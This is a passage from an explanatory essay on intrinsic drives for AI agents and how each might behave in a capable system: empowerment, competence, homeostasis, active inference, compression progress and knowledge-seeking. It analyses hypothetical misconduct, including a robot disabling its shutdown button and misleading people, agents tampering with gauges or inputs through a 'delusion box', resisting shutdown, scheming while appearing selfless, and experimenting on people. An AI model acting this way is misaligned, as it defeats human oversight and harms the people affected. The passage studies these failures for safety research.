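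Helping one person can also take options away from another. For example, an assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms for a manager leaves fewer for everyone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to empower one user in small grid worlds that contained a bystander. The bystander ended up with less influence than under a reference assistant in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated layouts, depending on the conditions. More capable assistants did not always do more harm.

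Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, replace influence with the ability to reach goals. Their measure of one person's power is

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)^ζ,

where the sum runs over a list of possible goals *g*, and *C*(*g*) is the probability that the person would reach *g* if she tried, with a discount for delay. They suggest ζ = 2, which favours reliable options. Someone who can be sure of reaching whichever of four goals she chooses has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. If she would succeed only half the time, the sum is 4 × 0.25 = 1, and she has 0 bits. Switches that serve no goal on the list add nothing, so a lot depends on who writes the list.

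Heitzig and Potham combine these scores across people, giving priority to those with the least power. They predict that a robot with this objective would avoid overwhelming people with options and would ask for confirmation before acting. In one example, where people press the wrong button 10% of the time, it asks once. It would usually let people pause it, but under most of the assumptions they tried, it would disable a button that destroys it, because destruction would permanently end its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate, or do research that only it could understand and so gain more power than it gave people.

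*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier paper on this kind of objective, argues that such effects may not be undesirable, since they occur only when they increase total human power. But the robot can act only on its own estimate of human power, and people would need the button most when that estimate was wrong.

### Competence and self-set goals

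A competence drive rewards an agent for getting better at doing things, while a learning-progress drive rewards it for getting better at predicting what will happen. An agent can learn to predict perfectly that a jammed box will stay shut without getting any better at opening it.

A simple design works in a loop. The agent picks or invents a goal, tries to reach it and records whether it succeeded. The code then calculates

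progress(*g*) = recent success rate at *g* − earlier success rate at *g*,

and the agent practises the goals on which it is making the most progress. Suppose it always opens plain lids, never opens combination locks, and has gone from opening 3 latches in 10 to opening 6 in 10. Its progress is 0 on the lids, 0 on the locks and 0.3 on the latches, so it practises latches. Once it has mastered them it will look for something else.

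Under Luc Steels's autotelic principle, which Salge and colleagues describe, an agent tries to stay in situations where learning is challenging but not overwhelming. The idea comes from the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's work on "flow", the state of being absorbed in a task.

Ji and colleagues use skills to measure empowerment, but a drive to learn skills and a drive for empowerment can lead to different behaviour. An agent that maximises empowerment looks for places from which it could use many skills, while an agent with a competence drive might stay in a corner for hours practising with one latch.

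In a capable system, a competence drive would continue as long as the agent could think of harder goals. It would also reward improvement regardless of the goal, so getting better at persuading guards to open doors would be rewarded as much as getting better at opening latches. Hewson (2024), in *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, warns that systems which generate their own goals may develop goals that conflict with people's interests.

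### Homeostasis

An animal's body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and other variables within a safe range, a process called homeostasis. A programmer can give a robot a similar drive with a cost such as

*D* = Σ *d*ᵢ²,

where *d*ᵢ is how far variable *i* lies outside its range. The reward for each step is the fall in *D*. If the battery should stay between 20% and 80% and the charge is 10%, then *D* is 100. Charging to 20% earns 100 points, and charging further earns nothing. Letting the battery run down on purpose does not pay, because the robot loses as many points on the way down as it earns on the way back up.

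A robot with every variable in range has no reason to do anything, like an animal in Hull's drive theory. This was a weakness in a theory of animals, but stopping once its needs are met may be an advantage for a machine. A robot rewarded for every unit of stored energy, by contrast, could go on collecting batteries indefinitely.

Whether a capable system would stop depends on the period the drive covers. If only the present charge counts, the robot can rest at 50%. If the robot minimises the expected penalty over the next ten years, it has a reason to secure its electricity supply, and then to reduce the risk of a power cut from one in a thousand to one in a million. The agent that kept rechecking its 32 paperclips had the same problem. The robot might also tamper with its battery gauge if the penalty depends on the gauge's reading.

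Homeokinesis, a more dynamic relative of homeostasis, rewards an agent for acting in ways its changing model can predict well. Salge and colleagues note that such agents tend to settle in stable, predictable surroundings, so designers have to add something to keep their behaviour varied.

### Active inference

Active inference grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of the brain. The agent has a model of the world and a probability distribution *P*(*o*) over the observations it expects to make, which also serves as its preferences. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes active inference as minimising the surprisal of observations, which is −log *P*(*o*). When the agent plans ahead, it usually scores each plan by

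*G* = −(expected value of log₂ *P*(*o*)) − (expected information gain),

and picks the plan with the lowest score. A plan therefore scores well if it leads to preferred observations, if it teaches the agent something about the world, or both.

Because both terms are in bits, the agent can trade one off directly against the other. Suppose it gives a warm room a probability of 0.6 and a cool one 0.3. The warm room is better by log₂(0.6/0.3) = 1 bit. If the cool room contains a note that answers an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, reading it is also worth 1 bit, and the agent is indifferent between the rooms. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, the note would have to provide 3 bits. The answer can be useless, as long as the question is part of the agent's model. An agent that sought information only for its usefulness would not give up any warmth for such an answer.

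In a capable system, exploration would fade as the agent resolved its uncertainties, and its preferences would then determine its actions. The agent might also gain control while exploring. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes the control an agent has from the control it believes it has, and reports that believed control increases as an agent of this kind explores. An agent that does not know a door is locked, for example, will overestimate its control.

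Critics object that the theory is unfalsifiable. They ask why an agent that avoids surprise does not sit in a dark room, where nothing surprising happens. Defenders reply that the agent expects light and food, so an empty dark room would surprise it. But if the agent did stay there, a modeller could equally say that it preferred darkness. Friston has accepted that the general principle cannot be falsified and has compared it to a principle of physics.

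The objection applies to the general theory, which can fit almost any behaviour if modellers choose the preferences after observing it, but not to a model whose preferences they fix beforehand. The example above predicts exactly how much warmth the agent will give up for one bit of information, and an experiment could prove that prediction wrong.

### Hard-wired costs and kindness

The computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed combining many built-in drives in one part of an agent. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes a cost module that calculates

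*C*(*s*) = Σ *u*ᵢ · *IC*ᵢ(*s*) + *TC*(*s*).

Each *IC*ᵢ is an intrinsic cost that programmers write in advance and training can't change. For example, a cost might be high near a fire, or low when the battery is full, when the agent meets a new situation or when people nearby look happy. Another module sets the weights *u*ᵢ to suit the current task. *TC* is a trained estimate of future costs. The agent predicts the results of several plans and chooses the one with the lowest total cost.

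LeCun made the formulas for the intrinsic costs unchangeable to keep the agent from drifting towards bad behaviour, but a capable agent might still find unintended ways to lower the costs. If the code measures happiness by detecting smiles, forcing people to smile would lower the cost as much as pleasing them. A concern for people would also have no effect whenever its weight was zero.

Hewson proposes kindness as an intrinsic motivation, because he worries about what happens when developers combine other built-in drives with training on human approval. A model with a drive for its own empowerment, for instance, might learn to appear selfless while scheming for power. He defines kindness as the motivation to maximise another individual's reward. His algorithm applies this to conversations:

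1. The model replies to a person's message.
2. It writes the answer that the person might give next.
3. The program swaps the names, so that the person's answer appears to be the model's own.
4. It scores the swapped conversation with the model's usual reward function and trains the model on the result.

The model is therefore supposed to learn to say things that lead to good outcomes for the other person. Hewson acknowledges that the method assumes people want what the model wants, and that it ignores third parties, so a user could ask for help being unkind to someone else. Training might also just teach the model to imagine people who are easier to please, since it writes both sides of the conversation. Hewson reports no experiments, so it is unknown whether the method would make a model kinder. The method is a small, early example of a larger research programme that uses human-like social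 drives to try to make AI systems safe.

### Which drives can be satisfied, and whom do they concern?

| Drive | Can it be satisfied? | Does it refer to anyone else? |
|---|---|---|
| Own empowerment | Only up to a limit that rises with new tools and longer plans | No |
| A person's empowerment | Only up to a similar limit | Yes, but bystanders may lose out |
| Competence | Not while the agent can find harder goals | No |
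| Homeostasis | Yes, unless the agent must also secure the future | Not in its usual form |
| Active inference | The search for information can run out; the rest depends on the preferences | Only if the preferences do |
| LeCun's intrinsic costs | Depends on the costs chosen | Some of the costs can |
| Hewson's kindness | Not while the other person's reward could be higher | Yes, but only to one person |

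A drive that can be satisfied gives an agent less reason to keep acquiring things, but it does not protect people who get in the way of the agent's target. A drive that refers to people gives the agent a reason to consider what happens to them, although the agent may pursue that drive without limit and against their wishes.

A designer could try to combine the two properties. Heitzig and Potham mention giving a robot some other job and requiring only that human power never fall below its starting level. Once the robot met that requirement, it would have no reason to increase human power further. They caution that in some situations no available action might meet the requirement. The requirement also wouldn't help people who had little power to begin with.

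## What would a powerful agent do if novelty or knowledge were its final goal?

Programmers usually add a curiosity bonus to a reward for something else, but Schmidhuber has suggested making curiosity an AI's only goal. In a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference about the future of AI, he proposed that the best and most moral goal for an AI would be compression progress, which means finding ever shorter descriptions of everything it has observed. He expected an AI with this goal to do science, figure out how the universe works and make art.

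Physics shows why this seemed plausible. Schmidhuber points out that Newton's law of gravity, though only a few symbols long, greatly shortens the description of falling apples and many other objects. General relativity shortened the description further by explaining observations that did not fit Newton's law. He calls an unusually large reduction in length a discovery. He mentions the risks only in passing, noting that his case for building in such a drive ignores the possibility that curiosity might "kill the cat".

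Schmidhuber does not seem to have expected this goal to keep people safe. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he put the chance that badly made AI wipes out humanity at "low for the next few months". He thought attempts to allow only provably friendly AIs were doomed, because users would give self-improving AIs many different goals, and physics and available resources would determine which AIs multiplied. The survivors would define which values were good. On that view, a curious AI could protect people only if it also competed well against the others.

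In April 2023, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, announced plans for TruthGPT, which he described as a "maximum truth-seeking AI" (Fortune, 2023). He said in an interview that such an AI would probably not wipe people out "because we are an interesting part of the universe" (Fox News, *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*).

Musk gave a fuller version of this argument in October 2026, in a podcast interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson. According to Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he said that a curious AI would see human civilisation as a valuable specimen of evolution, and that a human society on several planets would contain far more information than a dead universe. He expected a superintelligence to treat people roughly as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance and leaving them alone.

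Musk does not present this as a guarantee. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says ‘people will find ways to be happy’* reports that he joked in the same conversation, "I hope AI is nice to us." In another interview, covered in Népszava's *Elon Musk*, he did not withdraw his earlier estimate that AI has a 10–20% chance of wiping out humanity.

### The box that encrypts and then reveals

Yudkowsky was in the audience for Schmidhuber's talk in 2009, and he replied that an agent with this goal would do something quite different from science. It would do best by building devices that work like this:

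1. A box picks a secret key at random and does not show it to the agent.
2. The box encrypts something very regular, such as a million zeros, and sends the result to the agent. Without the key this looks like static, so the agent needs a million bits to store it.
3. The box reveals the key.
4. The agent replaces the million bits with the key and a short program that regenerates them.

If the key is 256 bits long and the program takes 2,000, the new description has 2,256 bits. The agent has saved 997,744 bits. A scientific discovery that saved 10,000 bits would be worth about a hundredth as much.

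The agent would earn slightly more from the next box, because it already has the program and would need to add only another 256-bit key, saving 999,744 bits. The thousandth box is as easy to build as the second, whereas scientific discoveries tend to get harder as the easy ones run out. The agent can also make the streams longer. A powerful agent with this goal would therefore have a reason to turn whatever materials and energy it could get into boxes and storage, and it would spend its time opening only boxes it had built for that purpose.

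*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) analyses a similar objection raised by Steve Rayhawk. It uses a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a short number called a seed into a long sequence that looks random. The agent stores the sequence, then looks up the seed. A 20-bit seed could stand for a sequence of 2²⁰ bits, or about a million, and a 30-bit seed for one of about a billion. The agent can make the saving in storage as large as it likes, although hardly anyone would find the sequence interesting.

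Looks adds that people do not simply maximise compression progress even when the subject interests them. One reason is how they value later rewards. Reinforcement learning usually discounts exponentially, so a reward *r* that is *t* days away is worth *r*γ^*t*. For people and many animals, its value is closer to *r*/(1 + *t*). If a person can have 10 points now or 15 tomorrow, this second formula values the options at 10 and 7.5, so the person takes the 10. If the choice is between 10 points in ten days and 15 in eleven, the values are 0.91 and 1.25, so the person prefers to wait. With exponential discounting, the preference would never reverse like this.

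People therefore tend to use up a pleasure too quickly when they control the pace. Looks suggests that they most enjoy experiences whose structure prevents this, even if those experiences offer less compression progress in total. A detective story that withholds the murderer's name until the last chapter might be an example. An agent that discounts exponentially would not have this reason to prefer the story to equally compressible data that arrived faster.

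### Can a designer rule out the boxes?

Whether the objection holds depends partly on how much computation the agent can do. Looks considers an agent that has unlimited time and counts only the length of a description. Without seeing the key, this agent can store the first few hundred bits of the stream and a short program that tries every possible key until one reproduces those bits. The program then uses that key to generate the rest. This description is about as short as one that contains the key, so revealing the key barely shortens the description.

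The agent's score could also include a penalty for running time, such as the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps. Trying 2²⁵⁶ keys at about 256 steps each takes 2²⁶⁴ steps, for a penalty of 264 bits. With the key, the agent needs about a million steps to regenerate the stream, for a penalty of only 20 bits. Revealing the key is then worth roughly 244 bits, and 41 boxes would be worth as much as the 10,000-bit discovery. Looks calculates an even smaller gain for Rayhawk's sequence, about the logarithm of the seed's length.

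But nobody could build an agent that tries 2²⁵⁶ keys. A computer testing a billion billion keys a second would need about 10⁵⁹ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Schmidhuber proposed the compression drive for agents with limited computing power, and those are the agents the objection applies to.

A designer might instead refuse to reward the agent for solving puzzles that it sets itself. This would be fairly easy if the agent picked the key, because Schmidhuber's design stores every action and observation, which would include the key. But in Yudkowsky's example the box picks the key and the agent does not know it, so the designer would have to withhold rewards for all data from equipment that the agent built, including telescopes and particle accelerators. Schmidhuber observes that physicists invent experiments to create data governed by unknown laws. The agent could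 also get around the rule by paying someone else to build the boxes.

Looks proposes weighting the data so that compressing a pseudorandom sequence would earn nothing, while compressing the contents of books or images of faces would earn something. He thinks this is less elegant than the original principle but perhaps more practical. But the designer would then have to decide what matters and encode it in the weights, which is the problem a single simple goal was supposed to avoid. A powerful agent would also look for whatever scored best under those weights. If images of faces earned a lot, it might have a machine draw millions of faces according to a secret formula and then look up the formula.

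Another option is to reward the agent for what it learns about the world instead of the storage it saves. Finding out which of 2²⁵⁶ equally likely keys a box uses provides 256 bits of information, however long the stream is, so the agent has no reason to make the streams longer. It might still make the keys longer, since learning a million-bit key would earn a million bits of reward if the agent treated each possible key as a separate hypothesis. If it treated the key as random and had no hypotheses about which one the box uses, learning the key would earn no reward. So the designer still has to specify which facts count as knowledge.

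### Agents that seek only knowledge

Several researchers have worked out what an ideal agent would do if its goal were knowledge or novelty. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* describes one whose only goal is to explore its world completely, and which needs no teacher or outside reward. It builds on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every program that could be producing its observations and treats shorter programs as more likely. No real computer could run AIXI, but researchers use such agents to study what a goal would lead to with unlimited computing power.

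Such an agent can keep score in two ways. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) distinguishes entropy-seeking agents from information-seeking ones. An entropy-seeking agent looks for observations it considers improbable, and scores each one by

−log₂ ξ(*o*),

where ξ(*o*) is the probability that the agent gave to observation *o* in advance. An information-seeking agent instead scores its information gain, as Schmidhuber's 1995 design did.

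In a world without chance, the two agents have the same goal. When chance is involved, the entropy-seeking agent has the same weakness as one rewarded for prediction error, because it could toss a fair coin forever and earn 1 bit for each toss.

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) showed that the information-seeking agent does not treat noise as information and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. An agent locked in a cell with nothing new to observe, for example, would never learn anything again.

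The people in charge of the agent may find this caution less welcome. Like agents with most other goals, the agent would have reasons to gather resources and to prevent anyone from switching it off. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning (2016)* points out that knowledge-seeking agents can concentrate entirely on exploring, because they do not have to balance it against using what they already know. This makes them efficient learners, but it also leaves them with no other goal that could make them stop.

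### The delusion box

Knowledge as a goal does have one clear advantage over many others. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a device that sits between an agent and the world and lets the agent program what it will observe. They call it a delusion box. It stands for any way in which a capable agent might tamper with its own inputs, and they compare what four kinds of agent would do with it:

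- A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of what it observes. It programs the box to show the highest possible reward at every step.
- A goal-seeking agent has a goal defined in terms of observations, such as seeing an open safe. It programs the box to show an open safe, as long as this is quicker than opening a real one.
- A prediction-seeking agent wants to predict its next observation correctly. It programs the box to repeat a simple pattern.
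- A knowledge-seeking agent wants to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. The box only shows it what it has programmed the box to show, so it learns nothing and goes back to observing the real world.

The reinforcement-learning agent does not need to be certain that the box works. Let *P* be the probability it gives to having a working delusion box, and let *r* be the average reward it expects without using it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least *P*. Not using it is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), which assumes a perfect reward if there is no working box. The agent will therefore use the box whenever *P* is above 1/(2 − *r*), and may use it at lower values. If it expects an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds.

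An agent that spends its time watching false rewards may not be harmless if the environment can alter its code, a case Ring and Orseau also consider. The reinforcement-learning agent could then lose its supply of perfect rewards, so under certain conditions it behaves exactly like an agent that only wants to survive. The goal-seeking agent might look for a safe place to use its box, which they suggest it could do by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. The knowledge-seeking agent protects its code too, because it has to stay intelligent to keep learning, but survival alone would not satisfy it.

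They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI with broad abilities like those of a person, because it does what its designers specified. This is an advantage, but it is not evidence that the agent would be good for people. An agent that stays interested in the real world also has more reason to interfere with it.

Their argument is also about ideal agents, which can work out every consequence of their own programs. A real agent can't do this, so it could program the box to compute something difficult and then be surprised by the answer. An agent that wanted compression progress might find the box especially useful, because it could have the box encrypt a regular stream with a random key from outside and reveal the key later.

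A goal of knowledge is also not the only way to avoid the problem. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes that an agent should score the state of the world as its model represents it, rather than score its raw observations. Such an agent would know that the safe is still shut, whatever the delusion box shows. This depends on an accurate model, but the paper points out that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. If designers can make this work, they can keep an agent in touch with reality and still give it a goal other than knowledge.

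### Are people the best use of an agent's resources?

Suppose that designers managed to build an agent that sought knowledge of the real world and was not distracted by noise or encrypted zeros. Musk's argument that it would keep people also needs the following premises:

1. People are a good enough source of information to justify the resources they use.
2. They will stay interesting.
3. An agent that finds people interesting will keep them alive and treat them well.

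A powerful agent seeking knowledge would keep people only if it expected to learn more from them than from other uses of the land, energy and materials they use, such as telescopes, physics experiments, new organisms or artificial societies. Musk compares humanity with a lifeless universe, and almost anyone would agree that humanity is more interesting, but the comparison leaves out these alternatives.

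An agent whose final goal was knowledge could learn more by studying several subjects than by studying only the most interesting one, because it would usually learn more in its first hour on a subject than in its thousandth. Suppose it has 110 units of energy. The *n*th unit spent on physics yields 1,000/*n* bits and the *n*th unit spent on people yields 100/*n*, so physics is ten times as informative to begin with. If the agent spends everything on physics, it learns about 5,282 bits. If it can keep people alive and study them for 10 units, and spends the other 100 on physics, it learns about 5,480 bits, so it keeps them alive.

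If keeping people alive takes 50 units, however, the total falls to about 5,130 bits and the agent is better off without them. People are just as interesting in both cases, so the outcome depends on how many resources it takes to keep them alive and what else the agent could do with those resources.

An agent that wanted to learn about humans may not need all of us. The error of an estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the sample size, so a sample of 10,000 people gives 1% of the error from a single person, and a sample of 8 billion gives about 0.001%. An agent interested in human digestion would therefore gain very little from studying the last 7.99 billion people. Studying languages, cities and economies would take more people, because these depend on large numbers living together, but it could still take far fewer than 8 billion, so even a strong interest in humanity does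 not protect each person.

An agent that could scan brains, copy every book and run accurate simulations of people would need living people only for what these left out. Nobody knows how much that would be, and an agent that cared about accuracy might keep some people to check its simulations against.

### Would the interest last?

An agent that could predict everything about people would find them no more rewarding than a clock it had mastered. Musk's own remarks imply that interest is conditional. In the October 2026 interview, he discussed the idea that our world is a computer simulation and advised, "just don't be boring". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Brands Sam Altman 'So Deceptive'* quotes him as saying that if we do live in a simulation, "any simulations that are boring will be truncated".

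Few people would feel safe if their survival depended on entertaining someone much more intelligent. Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Artificial Fun*, note that we might be unable to imagine what another mind finds fun. They also point out that people can enjoy a film again because they have forgotten the plot, whereas a more sophisticated mind would probably have an almost perfect memory. Such a mind might quickly run out of new things to find in human culture.

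The agent's interest in people could last a long time, though. People keep producing new music, technology and institutions, and they change their behaviour in response to what they learn. They would also respond to the agent's own actions. Ziesche and Yampolskiy also distinguish enjoying new information from enjoying a new way of processing old information, as when a mathematician finds a different proof of a known theorem. An agent that valued new methods as well as new facts could keep returning to the same people.

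An agent that seeks information will study complicated behaviour for as long as it keeps finding patterns, but it will ignore random behaviour, just as it ignores static. People may be unpredictable because they are complicated or because some of what they do is random. So even if a superintelligence could never predict people perfectly, that would not be enough to hold its attention.

### Being interesting and being well treated

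The premise about treatment is the weakest part of Musk's argument. An agent can learn about people by watching them, but experiments are often better. An agent that wanted to know how people respond to famine could wait for one or cause one. Causing one would be faster, and it would let the agent separate the effects of hunger from those of a war or drought that happened at the same time. The formula for information gain counts a bit gained by cutting off a city's food supply the same as a bit gained by asking a question.

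Musk's comparison with chimpanzees illustrates the problem. Some people who find chimpanzees fascinating set up reserves to protect them, while others have kept them in laboratories for medical experiments. Both groups were curious, so curiosity can't explain the difference. Those who protect chimpanzees usually care about their welfare or their survival as a species, and an agent that wanted only knowledge would lack that motive. Despite people's interest in them, chimpanzees are endangered because people want their forests for other purposes.

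An agent that wanted to know how societies develop by themselves might leave some people alone, since experimenting on them would change them. But it would probably also want to experiment on other people and compare the two groups. A peaceful, comfortable society might also become predictable sooner than one in turmoil, which would give the agent a reason to disrupt it.

### Curiosity as partial protection

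Even so, a goal of knowledge gives an agent some reason to keep people alive, whereas an agent that only wants paperclips values people only as a means to more paperclips. That reason is strongest when the agent is unsure what it will want to know later, because an agent that destroyed humanity could never get answers that only living people could provide. An agent that avoids traps to protect its future learning should be reluctant to destroy a unique source of information for the same reason.

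Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1% chance that living people will one day help it learn a million bits that it could not get in any other way. Keeping them alive is worth an expected 10,000 bits, even if it has no use for them now. Less than a billionth of the Sun's light reaches the Earth, so leaving that light to us would hardly slow the research of an agent that could gather energy throughout the solar system.

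This argument works best once an agent is already very powerful. Earlier on, it might depend on the same power stations, factories and land as people do, and people might be able to switch it off. Sparing them could then mean giving up a large share of its future knowledge. A small colony and a store of frozen embryos might also be enough to let it study people later. The argument therefore supports the survival of the species more strongly than the survival of the people alive at the time.

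Curiosity might be more useful as an addition to other goals. If designers only partly succeeded in making an AI care about people, an interest in people might lead it to keep them alive when its concern for them was too weak to do so alone. But curiosity could also make things worse by giving the AI a reason to keep people alive as experimental subjects. An AI with no interest in people would lack that reason, though it might kill them for their resources.

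Musk now also wants AI to have values that more directly concern how it treats people. In December 2026, he said that developers should try to instil American values such as freedom of action and freedom of thought, according to Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026). An AI that valued people's freedom for its own sake would have a reason to let them refuse to take part in an experiment, however much it might learn from them.

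## Would an AI trained for other goals come to want novelty for its own sake?

Developers train AI systems to write code, answer questions or do office work, and few would build one whose only goal is knowledge. All of these jobs still involve finding things out. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system could do such work well without coming to enjoy discovery. They develop Soares's point that a mind can seek information as a curious mind would, without being curious, as long as it can estimate what the information is worth.

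### What information is worth

The value of information, worked out earlier for a key in a blue or a red box, can be written as

VOI = E[max U(*a*)] − max E[U(*a*)],

where U(*a*) is the result of act *a*, max picks the best act and E is an average over what might be true. Only in the first term does the agent learn the facts before it chooses.

An agent that owns a sealed box can sell it unopened for 10 points, or open it and keep the contents, which are worth 30 points with a probability of 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Opening the box is worth 6 points on average, so the agent should sell. If it could X-ray the box first, the agent would open it one time in five and get 30 points, and otherwise sell it for 10, for an average of 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14. The X-ray is therefore worth 4 points.

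If the X-ray costs 5 points, an agent that calculates will decline it, because 14 − 5 is less than 10. A second agent, with a curiosity bonus of 3 for seeing inside a box, values the X-ray at 14 − 5 + 3 = 12 and buys it. Because of its curiosity, it ends up with 9 points on average instead of 10.

| Price of the X-ray | Calculating agent | Curious agent |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Buys | Buys |
| Between 4 and 7 | Declines | Buys at a loss |
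| Above 7 | Declines | Declines |

Anyone who saw the agents only when an X-ray took few points would think they had the same motives. The clearest way to tell them apart is to charge points for information they can't use. Once the box is sold, for example, the calculating agent will spend nothing to find out what was in it, while the curious agent will spend up to 3 points.

### Investigating on a hunch

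Yudkowsky and Soares consider an objection to this view. Someone might notice an odd patch of ground, dig it up for no particular reason and find treasure. It seems a mind that only calculated would have left the ground alone.

They reply that such a mind could learn from past cases that investigations that look pointless are sometimes useful. It could then adopt a policy, such as always investigating a strange squawking noise in the bathroom, but checking discoloured ground only when that takes little effort. If one odd patch in fifty hides something worth 100 points, digging gains 2 points on average, so the agent should dig whenever the effort would lose it fewer than 2 points.

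This reply makes the two motives harder to tell apart, since a calculating agent will also give up resources for some information with no obvious use. A fair test has to offer information the agent knows it can never use, perhaps because its work ends before the information arrives.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that human curiosity is well tuned. For a long time people were content to explain lightning as the work of an angry Thor, and students are often bored by the far more useful mathematics that really explains it.

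The curiosity bonuses that programmers use can be badly tuned too. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. When an agent starts the machine, it must permanently choose one of two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves the display off. Play mode does not reveal this, but the display responds to the agent's button presses with digits and random colours. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, so it has nothing to learn from playing.

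They proved that an agent which maximises a standard reward for surprising observations will always choose to play. An agent that maximises its empowerment, or a count-based bonus over 64 steps or more, will also always choose to play. Inspection is more informative, because an agent that inspects can work out how the display would have behaved, while an agent that plays may never find out whether the alarm will ring.

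### Cheesecake and titanium cubes

A mind can calculate when to try something new and when to stick with what it knows, a choice researchers call the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. An AI could therefore explore without boredom, though people also argue that without it an AI would keep repeating itself and never find anything better.

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and controls a billion galaxies. It might spend a million years and a whole galaxy's resources trying every plausible recipe, without making the same one twice. When further improvements became negligible, it would turn the other galaxies into its favourite cheesecake and eat that until the end of time. It would know that a human would find this boring, but would have no reason to care.

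A small calculation shows why it would stop exploring. Suppose each new recipe has a random tastiness between 0 and 1, and the agent decides in advance how many to try before settling on the best. It should try 44 recipes if it has 1,000 meals left and about 1,400 if it has a million, which is a much smaller share of its meals. An agent that valued novelty for its own sake would keep trying new recipes after that, and would get worse cheesecake on average.

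Yudkowsky and Soares argue that explaining how enjoyable curiosity is would not persuade an AI with other goals to adopt it. Their example is an AI that only wants to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. It correctly predicts that if it rebuilt itself to enjoy things, it would be happy and never want to change back. But it also predicts that its future self would spend resources on happiness and make fewer cubes, so it doesn't make the change. For the same reason, people would refuse a pill that made them care only about titanium cubes, even if they knew they would be glad afterwards to have taken it.

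The argument gives good reason to think that an AI without a liking for novelty would not choose to acquire one. It is much weaker as a prediction about trained systems, because they do not choose what training does to them. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this, writing that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about information, though probably not ones just like human curiosity.

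### Learners that cannot calculate yet

The agent had to know that the box had a one-in-five chance of holding something valuable to work out what the X-ray was worth. As one of Soares's readers objected, a system at the start of its training has no such knowledge and cannot yet plan.

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, define the value of information for an agent that is still learning:

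VOI(*s*, *h*) = V\*(*s*, *h*) − V\*(*s*, *h*₀).

Here V\*(*s*, *h*) is the most reward the agent could expect from situation *s* if it made the best use of its whole history *h*, and *h*₀ is what it knew at the start. Hours of television add a lot to *h* but are worth nothing if they can't help the agent get more reward. Searching an empty part of a maze is worth something, because it leaves less of the maze to search.

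Lidayan and colleagues point out that common reinforcement-learning algorithms do not account for this value. They see many curiosity bonuses as rough substitutes for it, which work when novelty brings useful information but fail on things like static, which is always new but carries no useful information.

Steven Byrnes expects developers to write a curiosity drive into the reward function of advanced AI by hand, as some already do, because he thinks training in complex environments will work badly without one. He adds that animals much simpler than humans seem to have such a drive, which suggests that it is very useful to a learner.

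Byrnes thinks an AI might not need the drive once it is intelligent enough to think about its own thinking. He compares it to a chess program, which does not need a built-in drive to protect its queen because it can learn that losing the queen usually loses the game. People also look for information without being curious, as when they read a boring book because they need to know what is in it.

Gwern's argument suggests that a system that first learns from human text may have less need for a drive to seek novelty. But that text would be less help to a system that has to discover things nobody has written down.

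Byrnes thinks curiosity would make an AI more capable but less aligned, meaning that its goals would match what people want less closely. He imagines an AI that finds him in a burning house. It cares about his welfare, but it is also curious about what people say and do when they are on fire, so it feels torn about whether to save him. An AI that wanted only to save him would still look for exits and fire hoses, because those would help.

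A curiosity drive might also have nothing to do with people. Byrnes worries that an AI could ignore the world and spend forever running Rule 110, a very simple program that keeps producing complicated patterns. Another participant in the discussion thought a drive for empowerment would avoid this problem, but agreed that no such drive should be an AI's only goal.

### When an added reward changes the best policy

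Whether an agent with a curiosity bonus ends up doing its original task depends on the form of the bonus.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a bicycle that has to reach a goal. Each move costs 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, a programmer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. One move forward and one back now earn 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 point, so the bicycle can earn more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had this problem in an experiment in 1998. They rewarded a program for steering a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for steering away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

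Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids this. The programmer gives every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adds

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′. If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal and γ is 1, then moving forward earns the 3 points and moving back loses them again. Going back and forth costs 2 points, exactly as it did without the bonus.

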